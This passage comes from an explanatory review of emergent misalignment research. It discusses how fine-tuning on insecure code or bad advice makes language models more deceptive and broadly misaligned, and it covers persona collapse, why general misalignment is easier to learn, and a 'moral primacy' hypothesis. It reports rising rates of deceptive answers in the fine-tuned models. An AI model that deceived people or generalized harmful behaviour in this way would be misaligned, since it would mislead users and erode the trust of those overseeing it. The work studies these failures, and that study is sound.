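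Deception is the behaviour most relevant to moral primacy, and the results for it are mixed. It increased in all eight models and increased more than any other behaviour for nine of the 13 datasets, as one might expect if honesty were central. But the standard misalignment rate explained only 28% of the variation in deception, compared with 79% for hostility to humans. If dishonesty were the core of a generally bad character, it should rise and fall with the other bad behaviours. The original models also already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time on these tests, so a modest rise could count as a large one.

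### Does the model lose its grip on character?

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to portray different characters. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each of 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. They compared the original models with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code.

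Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest possible rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The same character's answers to the same question also became less consistent, by an average of 75% on the researchers' measure after insecure code. Consistency also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of this loss has little to do with harmful content. The models kept most of their general knowledge, and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions perfectly.

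The insecure-code models also answered differently from models playing a villain. Most of them, answering as themselves, rated nearly all the moral values highly, including care and fairness. The original models rated those two values low when Costa and Vicente told them to play a toxic character.

To look for the same change inside one of the models, they used the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions the differences between characters effectively occupy. It is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. Four dimensions with a variance of 4 each give 16²/64, or 4, while variances of 13, 1, 1 and 1 give 16²/172, or about 1.5. At the model's final layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half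 a percentage point.

Moving every character towards evil by the same amount would leave this ratio unchanged, so a simple shift along an axis can't explain the drop. But a good-bad axis could still be involved, because if training exaggerated the differences between good and bad characters, more of the variance would lie along that axis and the ratio would fall. The more extreme answers also fit this explanation, as does the increased difference between the characters' average answers. Measuring whether the dimension that grows is the good-bad one would help show whether character was lost or exaggerated. Costa and Vicente accept that collapse can occur alongside a shift towards a darker persona.

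### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues offered a different kind of explanation in their 2026 paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become bad in general. They found that the general solution is more efficient, roughly meaning that it fits the examples equally well with a smaller change to the model. It is also more stable, because small disturbances to the model worsen the fit less.

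An invented example shows why efficiency matters. Suppose training must raise a model's tendency to give bad medical advice by 10 points, and can use two kinds of change to do it. Each unit of a general change raises that tendency by 5 points and bad behaviour elsewhere by 4. Each unit of a medical change raises bad medical advice by 2 points and affects nothing else. The general change alone would take 2 units, and the medical change alone would take 5. Training adjusts each in proportion to its effect per unit on bad medical advice, so it makes about 1.72 units of the general change and 0.69 of the medical one. The general change accounts for 86% of the increase in bad medical advice, and bad behaviour elsewhere rises by 6.9 points, although nothing in the training rewarded it.

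In this example, stopping halfway would give 5 points of bad medical advice and about 3.4 points of bad behaviour elsewhere, so the proportion stays the same. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues found a similar regularity in five real models in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). They trained the models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured unsafe answers in that subject and in others. They converted each rate to a position on a normal curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, the results from all the models lay close to one straight line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large changes mostly moved a model along the line. These settings reduced misalignment in other subjects mainly by making the model learn less of the unsafe behaviour it was trained on.

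Restricting training to certain layers did change the slope of the line. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. We would expect this if training the later layers gives less access to whatever produces the general change.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. This fits the optimisation account, although they tried only a few kinds of schedule.

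The optimisation account explains why training uses a general change when one is available and powerful, but not why it is powerful. Moral primacy could supply the reason, which would make the two explanations parts of one account. If a model has learned from human writing that dishonesty goes with many other faults, then making its whole character worse is an efficient way to produce dishonest answers. Nadaf makes the related argument that the persona subspace he found explains why the general solution is easy to learn.

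A trained habit can spread to new settings even when a model has no idea of good and evil. Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences of symbols, with no human writing. Each task had two acceptable kinds of answer, and the researchers arbitrarily called one of them misaligned. When they trained the model to give the "misaligned" kind for one task in one setting, it also gave that kind in other settings. But the habit spread much less to other tasks, whereas misalignment in ordinary language models often spreads across tasks. A shared idea of character is one thing that could connect different tasks in those models.

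Experiments with human-written data also suggest that immorality in the training data is not the only cause of the general change. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. People usually downvote an answer because it is wrong or unhelpful, not because its author is immoral.

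The two explanations would compete if the general solution were equally efficient for all kinds of bad examples. The direct test of moral primacy that is still missing, which would compare training on equally bad dishonest, incompetent and unfriendly answers, could also settle this question. Researchers would need to measure how much the model has to change to learn the general and narrow solutions for each kind of answer. If moral primacy explains why the general solution is more efficient, its advantage over the narrow one should be much bigger for dishonest answers than for the other two kinds.
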